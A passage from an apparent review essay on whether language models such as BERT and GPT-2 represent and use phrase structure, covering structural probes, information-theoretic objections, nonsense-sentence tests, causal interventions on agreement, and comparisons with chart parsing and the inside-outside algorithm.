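Accuracy on a control task also depends on the activations, not only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that it fell substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights, so it depends partly on how easily a probe can identify each word from the activations. Hewitt and Liang had noticed something similar within ELMo, where parts of speech were slightly easier to decode from the first layer but selectivity was higher in the second. Control tasks are still used, and *Understanding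 AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probe accuracy.

### What the sentence already determines

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. They define the information that activations R carry about an annotation T as the amount by which knowing R reduces our uncertainty about T:

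```
I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)
```

H(T) is the uncertainty about the annotation before we know the activations, and H(T | R) is what remains afterwards. A network computes its activations from the sentence S alone, and processing can't add information about the annotation, so

```
I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)
```

BERT almost certainly gives no two sentences exactly the same activations. If so, one could in principle work out the sentence from its activations, which then contain exactly as much information about the tree as the written sentence does. The argument doesn't depend on training, so it also applies to a network with random weights.

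We could also number all English sentences of up to fifty words in alphabetical order. Each number determines its sentence, and therefore everything we can compute from that sentence, including its tree. But nobody would say that the number has phrase structure.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that Hewitt and Liang pose a false dichotomy when they ask whether the activations encode the structure or the probe has learned the task. The best probe for measuring information is the most accurate one, however complex. They used such probes to estimate how much more information BERT's activations provide than the identity of the words alone. For the labels on dependency links, the gain was at most 12% in any language they tested. For parts of speech, they found a gain in only five of eleven languages.

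The usual reply is that ease of extraction matters more than the amount of information, and Pimentel and colleagues themselves ask for a more formal definition of ease of extraction. Hewitt and Manning's results show why ease matters. ELMo's first layer and the random layer had vectors of the same size, and if no two sentences share the same vectors, both layers contain all the information in the sentence. Yet the same kind of probe recovered 77.0% of the links from ELMo's first layer and 59.8% from the random layer, so the difference must come from how training arranged the information.

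Ease of extraction also bears on what the rest of the network could do with the tree. The probe distance can be written as

```
‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² = ‖B h_i‖² + ‖B h_j‖² − 2 (B h_i) · (B h_j)
```

The last term compares two transformed activations, just as an attention head compares a query with a key. An attention head in a later layer could therefore do much the same calculation as the probe. If only a very large probe could extract the tree, the network's remaining layers probably couldn't extract it either.

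*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures ease of extraction as the number of bits needed to send the annotations to someone who already has the activations. The total covers both the probe's mistakes and the effort of learning the task, so a probe that has to memorise its answers gets a worse score even if it ends up just as accurate as one that doesn't.

How easily a tree can be decoded is still a matter of degree, and it depends on which probes we allow. The probe also learns from annotated trees, but it can't be merely reproducing the annotations, because its distances also vary between sentences where the Universal Dependencies distance is the same. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (Chen and Chin, 2026) reports this result, using probes to compare syntactic theories.

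### Sentences without sense

In ordinary text, words linked in the tree are often also related in meaning. A probe could therefore connect "chef" with "baked" because chefs bake things, without using syntactic information in the activations. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested this with invented words in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021). They trained probes on normal sentences and tested them on sentences such as "I povicated your briticists very much", which have the same trees as real sentences from a UD treebank.

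All the probes did worse on the nonsense sentences. One, trained to predict the correct tree rather than all the distances, recovered an average of 15.4 percentage points fewer links from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. With this probe, BERT still beat the best simple baseline by 20.4 points. For the structural probe, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell measured the correlation between its distances and the tree distances, and compared it with a baseline that ignores the words and always gives the most typical tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank by 53%, and RoBERTa's by 77%. GPT-2's correlation fell to 0.580, just below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

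These results do not show that the models lack syntax, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not claim that they do. The probes were trained only on meaningful text, where meaning is a useful shortcut, so the probes may be at fault. Invented words are also difficult for the models, which have never processed them before. Chervenak, in *The Banana-Exporting Casino Imprisoned the Neutron*, avoided this second problem by using nonsensical combinations of real words. On a set of 500 sentences, the structural probe's accuracy on BERT still fell from 76.4% to 52.4% of links.

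Arps and colleagues found a much smaller drop, but they both trained and tested their probes on nonsensical sentences. We would expect this if the models carry syntactic information but a probe trained on normal text relies partly on meaning. The comparison is imperfect because Arps and colleagues decoded constituents rather than links and left at least a third of the words unchanged. But they also found that probes trained on the altered text relied on largely different parts of the activations than probes trained on normal text, which fits the same explanation.

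A model could also use meaning to build a genuine tree. People use meaning to decide whether "with the telescope" belongs with "saw" or with "the man", and that doesn't show that they lack syntax. The nonsense tests are therefore good evidence that ordinary probe scores overstate how much of the decoded tree comes from syntactic information, but weaker evidence about whether the model has a tree.

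We can also learn only so much from these scores. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell point out that a five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees if we ignore labels and directions, and some are far more common than others. With UD's labels and directions, there are over a billion. A probe that recovers 80% of the undirected links may have found mostly the easy ones, such as the link between "the" and "cabinet", and missed the ones that matter for agreement.

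### Probe accuracy and minimal pairs

If models rely on the trees that probes decode, we might expect models with better trees to make fewer grammatical mistakes. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained the structural probe and two other syntactic probes on each model and applied them to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP, a benchmark of English minimal pairs. They then checked whether the trees' accuracy predicted the model's accuracy on BLiMP.

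In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, the structural probe's accuracy explained only about 5% of the variation between models in grammatical accuracy, which was not statistically significant, and less than 1% for subject-verb agreement. Among 13 groups of constructions, the only significant relationship was for pairs like "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". Even this may be a coincidence, because a control probe trained on word similarity instead of syntax also predicted accuracy on one of the groups.

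With only 32 models, a weak relationship could easily go unnoticed, and a tree's average accuracy includes many links that are irrelevant to a given pair. So Agarwal and colleagues also checked, in four of the hardest test sets, whether the probe found the single link that seems to matter, such as the one between subject and verb, and whether the model chose correctly on the same sentence. In three of the four, the two results disagreed in 40 to 60% of cases for most models. Two unrelated results that were each right half the time would disagree in 50% of cases.

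This is strong evidence against treating probe accuracy as a measure of grammatical ability. It is weaker evidence that models don't use trees, partly because 21 of the 32 models work from left to right. These models give "are" a probability before they compute any activation for it, so a link decoded from that activation can't have influenced the choice of verb. A better test would decode the head of the subject at "cabinet", just before the choice. A model might also use a tree that it stores in a form these probes can't extract.

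Decodability supports a claim about the models themselves, because most of a sentence's tree is much easier to extract from a trained network than from a random one. For RoBERTa, this is true of constituents as well as dependencies. But the claim is only about what information is available. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, although the child's body does not use those bones to track its age. Many accounts of representation also require that a system use the information, which probes alone can't show.

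## Whether the model uses the structure it encodes

Researchers have to intervene on a network's activations to find out whether it uses the structure that a probe decodes, but most research on syntax in transformers doesn't do this. Graichen and colleagues classify 19% of the studies in their review as interventional and the rest as purely observational. They also report that probes succeed about equally often for every type of construction, although models handle some constructions much worse than others. This is another reason to doubt that a successful probe shows what a model uses.

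### Three criteria for representation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science into tests for neural networks. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

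In the running example, the property is the grammatical number of the subject phrase, the task is to choose between "are" and "is", and the activation is taken at "cabinet" in some middle layer. The information criterion is the easiest to meet, since it only requires that a probe can predict the subject's number from such activations in new sentences with attractors.

To test whether a model uses the information about grammatical number in an activation, an experimenter reduces that information and leaves everything else as it was. If the model uses it, its choice of verb should get worse in the way we would expect. In an example from one of Harding's referees, a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after "The man with the children". If the edit leaves both at 50%, the model was probably using number. If the model now gives 99% to "was", its output has changed, but the change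 has nothing to do with number.

It is hard to edit one property without changing others, because the same activation encodes many properties. In Harding's example, an edit removes information about the grammatical number of "man" and "children" from BERT's activations, and BERT no longer prefers the singular verb. But the edit also scrambles the information about the dependency tree. The experimenter wrongly attributes the change in BERT's preference to the loss of number information, when the damage to the tree information may have caused it. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give about the same results before and after the edit.

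Another difficulty is that nobody knows how the later layers extract the information, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. The edit has to make every successful probe less certain about number, as long as the probe extracts number in a way the later layers plausibly could. She suggests, for instance, counting only linear probes, and only the smallest that succeed. Some restriction is essential, because experimenters could find almost any structure in almost any network if they put no limits on the probe. They can only train a sample of the eligible probes and control for a limited list of other properties, so Harding treats the support for a claim about representation as a matter of degree.

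### Agreement errors as misrepresentations

Suppose a model gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The activation at "cabinet" may wrongly encode the subject as singular, or it may correctly encode a plural that the later layers fail to act on. Harding's test for misrepresentation is to correct the activation, again leaving other properties alone, and see whether the output improves:

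| Number decoded at "cabinet" | After setting it to plural | Probable source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | "are" gains probability | The activation misrepresented the subject |
| Singular | No change | The later layers do not rely on this activation for number |
| Plural | Nothing to correct | Something other than this activation |

GPT-2's mistakes with singular subjects may belong in the last row. The subject's number still affected the probability of "is" in those cases, so GPT-2 may have encoded the number correctly but had a general bias toward "are" that outweighed it.

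Even the first row is open to doubt, because an activation that encodes "singular" after "The keys to the cabinet" could be a wrong representation of the subject's number or a correct representation of the nearest noun's. We can't tell which from one sentence. If activations at this position match the subject in nearly all sentences with attractors, and the model chooses the wrong verb when they don't, we can reasonably say that they represent the subject's number and are sometimes wrong. If they always match the nearest noun, the model doesn't represent the subject's number there.

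Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps criteria much like Harding's first two but rejects the third, misrepresentation. For Yetman, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information to produce robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman leaves out misrepresentation because he denies that correct representations explain success and incorrect ones explain failure. For example, someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways will do fine with a map that gets only the highways right.

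These examples show that accuracy and success do not always go together, as may have been the case in GPT-2. They are compatible with the criterion as Harding states it, which requires only that a representation can be wrong, as Yetman's second map mostly is. They are a bigger problem for Harding's test. If a network's later layers systematically reversed the grammatical number they received, correcting a wrong activation would make the output worse. A failed correction is therefore weak evidence that there was no representation. Harding's criterion is still worth keeping for grammar, since we need some notion of error to distinguish a state that represents the subject's number from one that represents the number of the nearest noun.

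Yetman's other objection seems to me more important for phrase structure, though it applies more broadly. The objection is that Harding ties each representation to a single task, whereas a map of Toronto helps its owner get between any two points in the city. A constituent is also supposed to serve many purposes, so this objection fits well with Davies's demand for a common cause.

### Erasing number from BERT

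The simplest way to test whether a model uses information it encodes is to erase that information. To erase grammatical number, an experimenter trains a linear classifier to distinguish the activations for singular and plural words, then removes the direction the classifier relies on. A new classifier may still detect number, so the experimenter removes the direction it uses too, and repeats this until new classifiers do little better than chance. The network's remaining layers then run on the edited activations.

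In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), Lasri and colleagues found that erasing information about number from BERT impaired its subject-verb agreement. They chose number because linguists understand it well and it allows simple hypotheses about how information passes from the subject to the verb.

Erasing information about number cannot show whether the model uses phrases to find the right noun. It would harm a model that finds the head of the subject in a tree, but also one that always copies the number of the first noun, because both depend on a noun's number. To tell these models apart, an experimenter has to change which noun is the head while keeping each noun's number the same.

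### Moving a verb into a relative clause

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues did something close to this with BERT in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021). In "The skater the officers love is happy", "the officers love" is a relative clause, a clause that modifies a noun. The verb "is" stands outside the clause and agrees with "skater". If BERT wrongly encoded the verb's position as inside the clause, it should be more likely to make the verb agree with "officers" and choose "are".

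They first trained linear classifiers to distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them. The training data had 4,800 sentences for each of five types of relative clause, with similar sentences without relative clauses as controls. All the verbs were in the past tense so that the classifiers could not use visible number agreement. The training produced eight directions in BERT-base's 768-dimensional activation space that carry information about the clause boundary.

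They then hid "is" or "are" in test sentences and changed the activation at the hidden word, one layer at a time. Unlike erasure, their method can push the activation to either side of the boundary. Here is a simplified version with a single boundary direction, in which positive numbers mean "inside":

```
                         everything else     boundary
original (outside)              5               -1
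erased                          5                0
edited to "inside"              5               +4
edited to "outside"             5               -4
```

The edit sets the sign and makes the number four times larger, the strength that Ravfogel and colleagues used in their main experiments.

When one noun was singular and the other plural, the edit to "inside" raised the probability of the wrong verb by up to 14 percentage points, from about 8%. The probability did not change significantly when the nouns had the same number or the sentence had no relative clause. Edits along random directions did not produce this pattern. We would expect these results if BERT uses the boundary to select a noun, and they are hard to explain if the edit merely damaged the activation or changed the grammatical number stored in it.

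The edit to "outside" reduced errors by at most 2 points, but BERT was already right 95% of the time. Among the sentences BERT got wrong before the edit, it reduced the probability of error by up to 16 points. This resembles Harding's test for misrepresentation, with a misplaced boundary causing the agreement error. But the edit also strengthens a boundary that BERT has encoded correctly but weakly. Since these sentences were selected for their errors, many kinds of disturbance could also bring BERT's odds of error closer to even, so a comparison with random edits is especially important here.

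Ravfogel and colleagues found that classifiers could detect the boundary in every layer of BERT-base, but their edits had the predicted effect only in layers 5 to 8 of 12. This is direct evidence that a model can encode structural information in layers where changing it has little effect on the output. It doesn't prove that the other layers don't use the boundary, because the methods were linear and the later layers are non-linear.

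Even the strongest edit left most of the probability on the correct verb. BERT may also store the boundary in other directions or at other positions, or it may use a cue that doesn't involve clauses, such as which noun comes first. The experiment shows that the boundary affects BERT's predictions, but not that BERT relies on it alone.

BERT's encoding of clause boundaries also seems to be partly shared across types of relative clause, but not across all types of clause. Directions learned from one type of relative clause affected agreement in sentences with other types, though less strongly. They had no significant effect in sentences like "The bankers knew the officer is nice", where the embedded clause "the officer is nice" is not a relative clause.

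### Patching activations from another sentence

Classifiers are not always necessary, because another sentence can supply the replacement activation. This method, activation patching, works as follows:

1. Run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and on "The key to the cabinet", and save the activations.
2. Run it on the first text again, but replace the activation at one position and layer with the one from the second text.
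3. Let the later layers compute as usual, and measure how much probability moves from "are" to "is".
4. Repeat this for other positions and layers.

Meng's Eiffel Tower experiment, in which restoring activations brought back "Paris", was a version of this. For agreement, patching can trace how grammatical number moves through the model. In a left-to-right model, the word vectors of the two texts differ only at "keys" and "key", so before the first layer only a patch there can have an effect. After the last layer, only a patch at "cabinet" can have an effect, because the model predicts the next word from that position. Patching the layers in between shows where the information moves from one position to the other.

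This pair of texts cannot reveal whether the model transfers a number or something more structural. A better pair would be:

```
Receives the patch:    The key near the cabinets probably ___     is
Supplies the patch:    Near the keys the cabinet probably ___     is
```

The correct verb is "is" in both cases. Suppose an experimenter copies the activation at "probably" from the second text into the first. If the activation carries "the subject is singular", the model should still predict "is". If it carries "the subject is the noun just before this word", and later layers use that noun's number, the model should switch to "are", because the noun there in the first text is "cabinets". A switch would be evidence that the model uses a relation between positions. That would be closer to phrase structure than number is, although the model might have identified the subject without building any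 phrases. If the model still predicted "is", the experimenter would need another patch to check that this activation affects the verb at all.

### Circuits for agreement and for gaps

Patching one activation at a time shows where information matters, but not how the parts of the network work together. Researchers therefore look for a circuit, the part of the network that is causally responsible for a particular behaviour. They measure how much each component and connection affects which verb the network predicts, keep those with the largest effects, and disable the rest. If the remaining network still predicts the right verb, the circuit is sufficient for the task. They can also disable only the circuit to check whether it is necessary.

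According to Millière and Buckner, Marks and colleagues identified an interpretable circuit for subject-verb agreement in a 2024 study. Graichen and colleagues describe a related study from the same year, in which Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a mechanism for agreement in English and Spanish in the model Gemma 2B. Pushing the relevant activations for Spanish sentences in the direction of the English ones flipped the number of the Spanish verb. This is good evidence that the two languages share a signal for number. But a circuit that carries number from the subject to the verb could be the same whether or not the model has grouped the subject's words, so we would also need to know how the circuit finds the right noun.

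Filler-gap dependencies are more promising. In "Brett knew what many waiters find", the filler "what" is understood as the object of "find", where there is a gap. Boguraev and colleagues (2025) used interventions to study the mechanisms that different filler-gap constructions share. Such a mechanism connects two positions in the sentence, so it is more than a feature of a single word. But a model could make this connection without a tree, by keeping track of an unused "what" until it reaches a verb without an object. The best evidence for phrases would come from islands, which are phrases that a filler outside them cannot be linked into. If the mechanism switched off inside an island, and an edit to the island's boundary switched it on again, the model would be using a phrase boundary to control the dependency.

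Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, looked at many more constructions in less detail. They tested seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on all 67 types of minimal pair in BLiMP. For each type, they found the 1% of units (single numbers in the layers' outputs) whose size differed most between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. When they searched each half of the sentences separately, 63% to 95% of the units were the same, depending on the type.

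They then set these units to zero and tested the models on sentences not used in the search. Accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 when they zeroed randomly chosen units. The drop varied widely between models and was 20.9 points for Gemma but only 0.8 for DeepSeek. These units therefore clearly matter in some models, but the evidence for DeepSeek is weak.

Subject-verb agreement, agreement between a determiner and its noun ("that chair"), and agreement between a word like "themselves" and its antecedent shared 15% to 23% of their units with one another, compared with 6% to 8% with other constructions. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category for the models, and they found a similar pattern in Russian and Chinese.

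The overlapping units are evidence that the model's grammar has a common category of agreement, but they leave open whether the model represents "the keys to the cabinet" as a phrase. All three types of agreement require two words to match in features such as number, and the overlapping units might contribute to that comparison after the model has found the words in a different way for each type. In "that chair" the two words are adjacent, so the model doesn't need a tree to find them.

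### Whether the pieces make a tree

Experiments have found only a few of the pieces of a tree, and the pieces also have to fit together. If a model had a state for every boundary and used it wherever grammar requires, it would seem unfair to ask for a tree as well, because a tree just records which words belong together and how the groups nest.

The boundary in BERT shows what is missing. Ravfogel and colleagues assumed that no relative clause contains another, so their feature has only two values, inside and outside. Take the sentence "The keys that the man the neighbours know wants are on the table", which is hard to read but grammatical:

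| Verb | Relative clauses around it | Value of the feature | Agrees with |
|---|---|---|---|
| know | 2 | inside | neighbours |
| wants | 1 | inside | man |
| are | 0 | outside | keys |

The feature distinguishes "are" from the other two verbs, but it has the same value for "know" and "wants", which agree with different nouns. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest replacing it with a number for clause depth. If changing this number from 1 to 2 at "wants" made the model prefer "want", the model would be using nested structure. But clause depth gives no information about smaller phrases such as "to the cabinet".

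A model might also use separate mechanisms for different constructions. It might use clause boundaries only for agreement, and have one method for finding gaps and another for choosing pronouns. Its outputs would respect phrase structure in each case, but no single internal state would serve as the phrase in all of them. The partial overlap between constructions is compatible with this, and also with a single structure that several mechanisms use.

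An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by making one edit and measuring several effects. Suppose researchers found an edit that changed how the model grouped the ambiguous phrase "the key to the cabinet and the drawer", from one key for both to a key and a separate drawer, and made it prefer "are" to "is" after the phrase. If the model uses the phrase, the same edit should also make it prefer "them" to "it" after "She found the key to the cabinet and the drawer and photographed". An edit that changed only the phrase's number could have both effects, so the researchers should also ask the model how many things the key opens. If a single edit changed all three answers, it would be reasonable to say that the model uses the phrase. If each answer required a different edit, the model would have several ways of respecting phrase structure but no shared representation of the phrase.

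## Whether the computation amounts to parsing

A network could have states for phrases, and use them to predict words, without building the phrases the way a parser does. Algorithmic correspondence, the strongest attribution, also requires the network's steps to match the parser's. Those steps involve more than the phrases in the finished tree, because a parser usually has to consider some phrases that don't end up in the tree.

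### Filling a chart

The phrase "old men and women" has two analyses:

```
[old [men and women]]       the women are old too
[[old men] and women]       only the men are said to be old
```

A simple grammar would join the nouns with a three-part rule, NP → NP Conj NP, where Conj is a conjunction such as "and". The CKY algorithm combines only two items at a time, so we split the rule by inventing a symbol, ConjP, for "and women":

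```
NP → Adj NP          NP → NP ConjP       ConjP → Conj NP
NP → men | women     Adj → old           Conj → and
```

The algorithm fills in a table, or chart, with one cell for every stretch of adjacent words. It starts with single words and works up to longer stretches:

```
                      last word
first word     old      men      and      women
old            Adj      NP       -        NP, NP
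men                     NP       -        NP
and                              Conj     ConjP
women                                     NP
```

For "old men", it finds an Adj followed by an NP, which the first rule combines into an NP. No rule combines an NP with a Conj, so the cell for "men and" stays empty. The cell for all four words gets an NP in two ways, by combining "old" with "men and women" or "old men" with "and women".

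The chart contains both "old men" and "men and women", but no single tree does, because the two phrases overlap. The chart for a 25-word sentence has only 325 cells, although there are about 1.3 trillion ways to bracket the sentence in pairs.

A network that matched this algorithm would need a state for every filled cell and would compute each state from the states for its parts. If an experimenter removed the state for "old men", the network should lose the reading on which only the men are old and keep the other. Removing the state for "and women" should eliminate both readings, because both are built from it. A network that weighed separate cues for each reading need not behave this way.

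A transformer has one vector per word at each layer instead of a table, so several cells would have to share a vector. If a left-to-right model stores each stretch of words at its last word, the vector at "women" has to hold four cells, for "women", "and women", "men and women" and the whole phrase.

### A grammar is not a parser

A grammar determines which trees a sentence can have, but it doesn't specify how to find them, in what order, or with how much memory. Robert Berwick and Amy Weinberg asked in *The Grammatical Basis of Linguistic Performance* (1984) how directly a language processor must follow the grammar we attribute to it. Linguists call this the question of type transparency. The strictest answer is that each rule of the grammar corresponds to one step of the processor. A looser answer allows the processor to use a different grammar, as long as we can recover the original grammar's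 trees from the ones it builds.

Even the chart above counts as parsing only under the looser answer. The original grammar has no phrase "and women", but deleting every ConjP from the chart's trees gives back the original trees. It would be unreasonable to deny that a network parses just because it has a state for "and women".

If the standard is too loose, however, a computation can count as parsing just by resembling it. In *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, Wei (2026) trained a tiny cellular automaton, a grid whose cells repeatedly update themselves from their neighbours, to distinguish valid arithmetic expressions from invalid ones. It had 18,658 parameters. After training, the values in the grid correlated at about 0.71 with the chart built by the CKY parsing algorithm, and they emerged in a similar order, from short stretches of the expression to long ones.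 The same design developed almost no pattern when Wei trained it on languages that need no nesting.

Wei calls the result functionally aligned with CKY but formally distinct from it, which seems right. But the network's design made this alignment easier to achieve. Its grid has one cell for each pair of positions, as a chart does, and the answer comes from the cell that spans the entire expression. A transformer would have to learn this layout.

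### Networks trained on a known grammar

If experimenters generate the training text from a grammar, they know the correct tree for every sentence and can rule out help from meaning. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, did this with seven artificial grammars. In the hardest ones, each tree has seven levels, with only three distinct symbols available at each level below the root. Every symbol expands into two or three symbols on the next level, and the strings are typically 200 to 350 symbols long. With so few distinct symbols, the same short string can come from many different phrases, so a parser has to consider much of the surrounding text to find the right tree.

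They trained transformers of the same size as the smallest GPT-2 on 4.9 billion symbols of such text. Given the first 50 symbols of a new string, the trained networks usually completed it without breaking any rule. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained linear probes to predict, for each symbol in the string, which phrase it belonged to at every level of the tree. For the hardest grammar the accuracies were as follows:

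| Level of the tree | Trained network | Trained, with fixed attention | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the symbols | 100% | 100% | 71.3% |
| Next level up | 97.7% | 98.2% | 49.9% |
| Middle level | 95.2% | 95.8% | 44.6% |
| Next level up | 93.3% | 93.2% | 59.1% |
| Just below the root | 94.2% | 93.5% | 68.6% |

The probe could identify a phrase using only the vector at the phrase's last position or its immediate neighbours. A left-to-right chart parser would most naturally store the phrase there.

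The attention patterns also resembled a parser's. To combine "old men" with "and women", a network that stores phrases at their last words has to move information from "men" to "women". Allen-Zhu and Li first subtracted the average attention for each distance, since attention heads tend to favour certain distances whatever the text. The remaining attention was strongest from the end of one phrase to the end of an adjacent one. They conclude that the networks largely mimic dynamic programming, CKY's general method of solving small problems once and reusing the answers in larger ones. They don't claim to have found a particular parser, because there are exponentially many ways to carry out the same method.

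The column for fixed attention shows results for a network in which each of eight attention heads always averages over a fixed number of preceding symbols, from 1 to 255, whatever those symbols are. This network cannot direct its attention to the ends of phrases, but a probe recovers the tree from it just as well. It also predicted the next symbol more accurately than the standard GPT-2 design did, though less accurately than the best networks. So the parser-like attention pattern isn't necessary for encoding the phrases, and we can't infer from the pattern alone that the other networks rely on it.

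The probes also tested only for phrases in the correct tree. A chart parser has cells for other possible phrases too, like "men and women" when the correct reading is "[old men] and women". A network that stored only the correct phrases would have the result of the parse, but might not have reached it the way a chart parser does.

### How large a parser would have to be

Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, studied networks that predict hidden words, as BERT does. They focused on the inside-outside algorithm, a version of chart parsing for grammars whose rules have probabilities. Suppose the rules for NP in the example have these:

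```
NP → Adj NP   0.3     NP → NP ConjP   0.2     NP → men   0.25     NP → women   0.25

inside("old men")     = 0.3 × 0.25      = 0.075
outside("old men")    = 0.2 × 0.25      = 0.05
product               = 0.075 × 0.05    = 0.00375
both readings         = 0.00375 × 2     = 0.0075
```

The inside probability is the probability that an NP produces exactly the words "old men". The outside probability covers everything around those words, here the rule that joins "old men" to "and women" and the choice of "women". Their product is the probability of the reading in which "old men" is a phrase. The other reading uses the same rules and is equally probable, so "old men" has a 50% chance of being a phrase. The algorithm computes the inside probabilities from short stretches of words to long ones, and the outside probabilities from long to short.

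Zhao and colleagues proved that a transformer can run this algorithm exactly. They also proved that, when text comes from such a grammar, no method predicts hidden words better than the algorithm does. Training might therefore lead a network towards the algorithm, but a network could make the same predictions by other means.

For a 25-word sentence and a 1,600-symbol grammar taken from the Penn Treebank, the exact construction needs about 50 layers, 1,600 attention heads per layer and vectors of 80,000 numbers. BERT has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and vectors of 768 numbers. Zhao and colleagues therefore kept only the most common phrase symbols and compressed their probabilities. This reduced the number of heads to 15, while the F1 score of the resulting trees fell only from 78.8 to 71.3. But the smaller version still needs 51 layers for a 25-word sentence (about two per word), over four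 times as many as BERT has.

A different algorithm could need fewer steps. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) presents an exact construction whose number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the sentence's length, because it processes many stretches of the sentence in parallel. The construction requires a transformer that runs the same layers repeatedly and has extra blank tokens as working space. Ordinary language models have neither, and the paper also notes that what a transformer can express does not show what it learns.

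To find out what training produces, Zhao and colleagues trained several networks on text generated from the treebank grammar. They then trained probes to recover the trees, and the probability that a given stretch of words is a phrase according to the inside-outside algorithm. These are the results on real treebank sentences, using a small neural network as the probe:

| Network | F1 of decoded trees | Correlation, 2-word stretches | Correlation, 10-word stretches |
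|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 71.3 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 3 layers | 70.2 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 1 layer | 64.9 | 0.88 | 0.68 |

Trees decoded from the word vectors that enter the first layer scored below 41, so the networks add information about phrases. Zhao and colleagues think the correlations suggest that training encourages networks to approximate the inside-outside algorithm.

I think the results from smaller networks make it doubtful that the computation amounts to parsing. A one-layer network can move information between words only once, so it cannot build a ten-word phrase out of shorter phrases over several rounds. Yet its scores come most of the way to those of the 12-layer network. The three-layer network nearly matches the 12-layer one and predicted hidden words slightly better. Much of what these probes detect must therefore come from a simpler calculation, perhaps one that estimates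 where phrases begin and end from nearby words. The larger networks may do something closer to the algorithm, but these scores are not good evidence that they do.

### Learning a grammar in stages

More recent experiments examine how networks acquire an artificial grammar. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) calls the earlier studies "postmortem" because they examined only networks that had finished training. Parley's grammar has three layers of rules with eight symbols at each level, and its sentences can have 1,872 different tree shapes. The network has to predict the last symbol. Parley tested it only on sentences in which every phrase has three parts, a shape that occurs about once in 8,000 training sentences.

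Because the grammar's rules are random, Parley could calculate how well a predictor would do if it used only the lowest layer of rules, the lowest two, or all three. During training, the network's error fell in steps and levelled off near the calculated values. At first the network used only the last two or three symbols and its early layers. By the end of training, probes found the highest phrases most clearly in the network's middle layers, while the later layers gradually refined the prediction. This sequence of layers resembles the upward and downward passes of the inside-outside algorithm.

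A match with an error level calculated in advance is less likely to occur by chance than a high probe score. Such a match is good evidence that the network learned to use the grammar one layer at a time, but it does not show which steps the network takes.

The algorithm a network learns also depends on what its training text requires. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) reports that Zhou and colleagues found that year that if all the training sentences have the same tree shape, the upward pass is enough and a single final layer can replace the downward pass. Trained transformers can learn this shortcut. We should therefore expect a network to learn a full parser only if its training text requires one, and it isn't obvious that English does.

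### Parse states in GPT-2

A model that reads English from left to right often can't determine a sentence's tree from the words it has read so far. "Even though the band left the party" might continue with "I stayed", which makes "the party" the object of "left", or with "went on", which makes it the subject of a new clause. In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) looked in GPT-2 for the state of a shift-reduce parser partway through such a sentence.

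Eisape and colleagues' parser can take in the next word or link the top two items on its stack in either direction. They trained three kinds of probe to predict these actions from GPT-2's activations. One applies the distances from Hewitt and Manning's structural probe to the top two words on the stack. Another feeds the activations for those two words into a small neural network. The third has no stack and can draw on all the words so far. The small neural network produced the most accurate trees, and Eisape and colleagues conclude that language models learn "stack-like representations of syntax".

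However, the stack is part of the probe. An ordinary program keeps track of which words are on it, and the probe reads GPT-2's activations only for the words that the program selects. If this probe does better than one without a stack, then a stack helps to extract trees, but GPT-2 may not have one.

The better evidence comes from an intervention by Eisape and colleagues, who adjusted GPT-2's activations to make the probe favour one of the two parses. When they favoured the parse without an object, continuations like "went on" became about eight times as probable at the most responsive layer (they also report the increase as 3 nats, which would be about twenty times). Edits based on the other two probes did not have the predicted effects, and they describe the effects overall as small in absolute terms. The intervention shows that GPT-2 uses information about whether "left" has an object,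 which is one decision in a parse, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 reaches that decision as a shift-reduce parser would.

Hanna and Mueller (2024) object in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* that this probe assumes a mechanism the model is unlikely to have. They searched for the mechanism without assuming a parser, in the small model Pythia-70m and in Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They measured how much each feature affected the model's prediction of the next word after texts like "After the politician signed the bill", where a comma suggests that "the bill" is the object of "signed" and "was" suggests that it is the subject of the next clause.

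Some of the important features in Pythia responded to subjects, objects or the ends of clauses. Switching the subject features on and the object features off, and moving the end of the clause to the verb, reversed Pythia's preference from the comma to "was". Changing the same number of random features had no effect. Features for both readings were usually active together, which we would expect if the model represented both readings at once, as a chart does.

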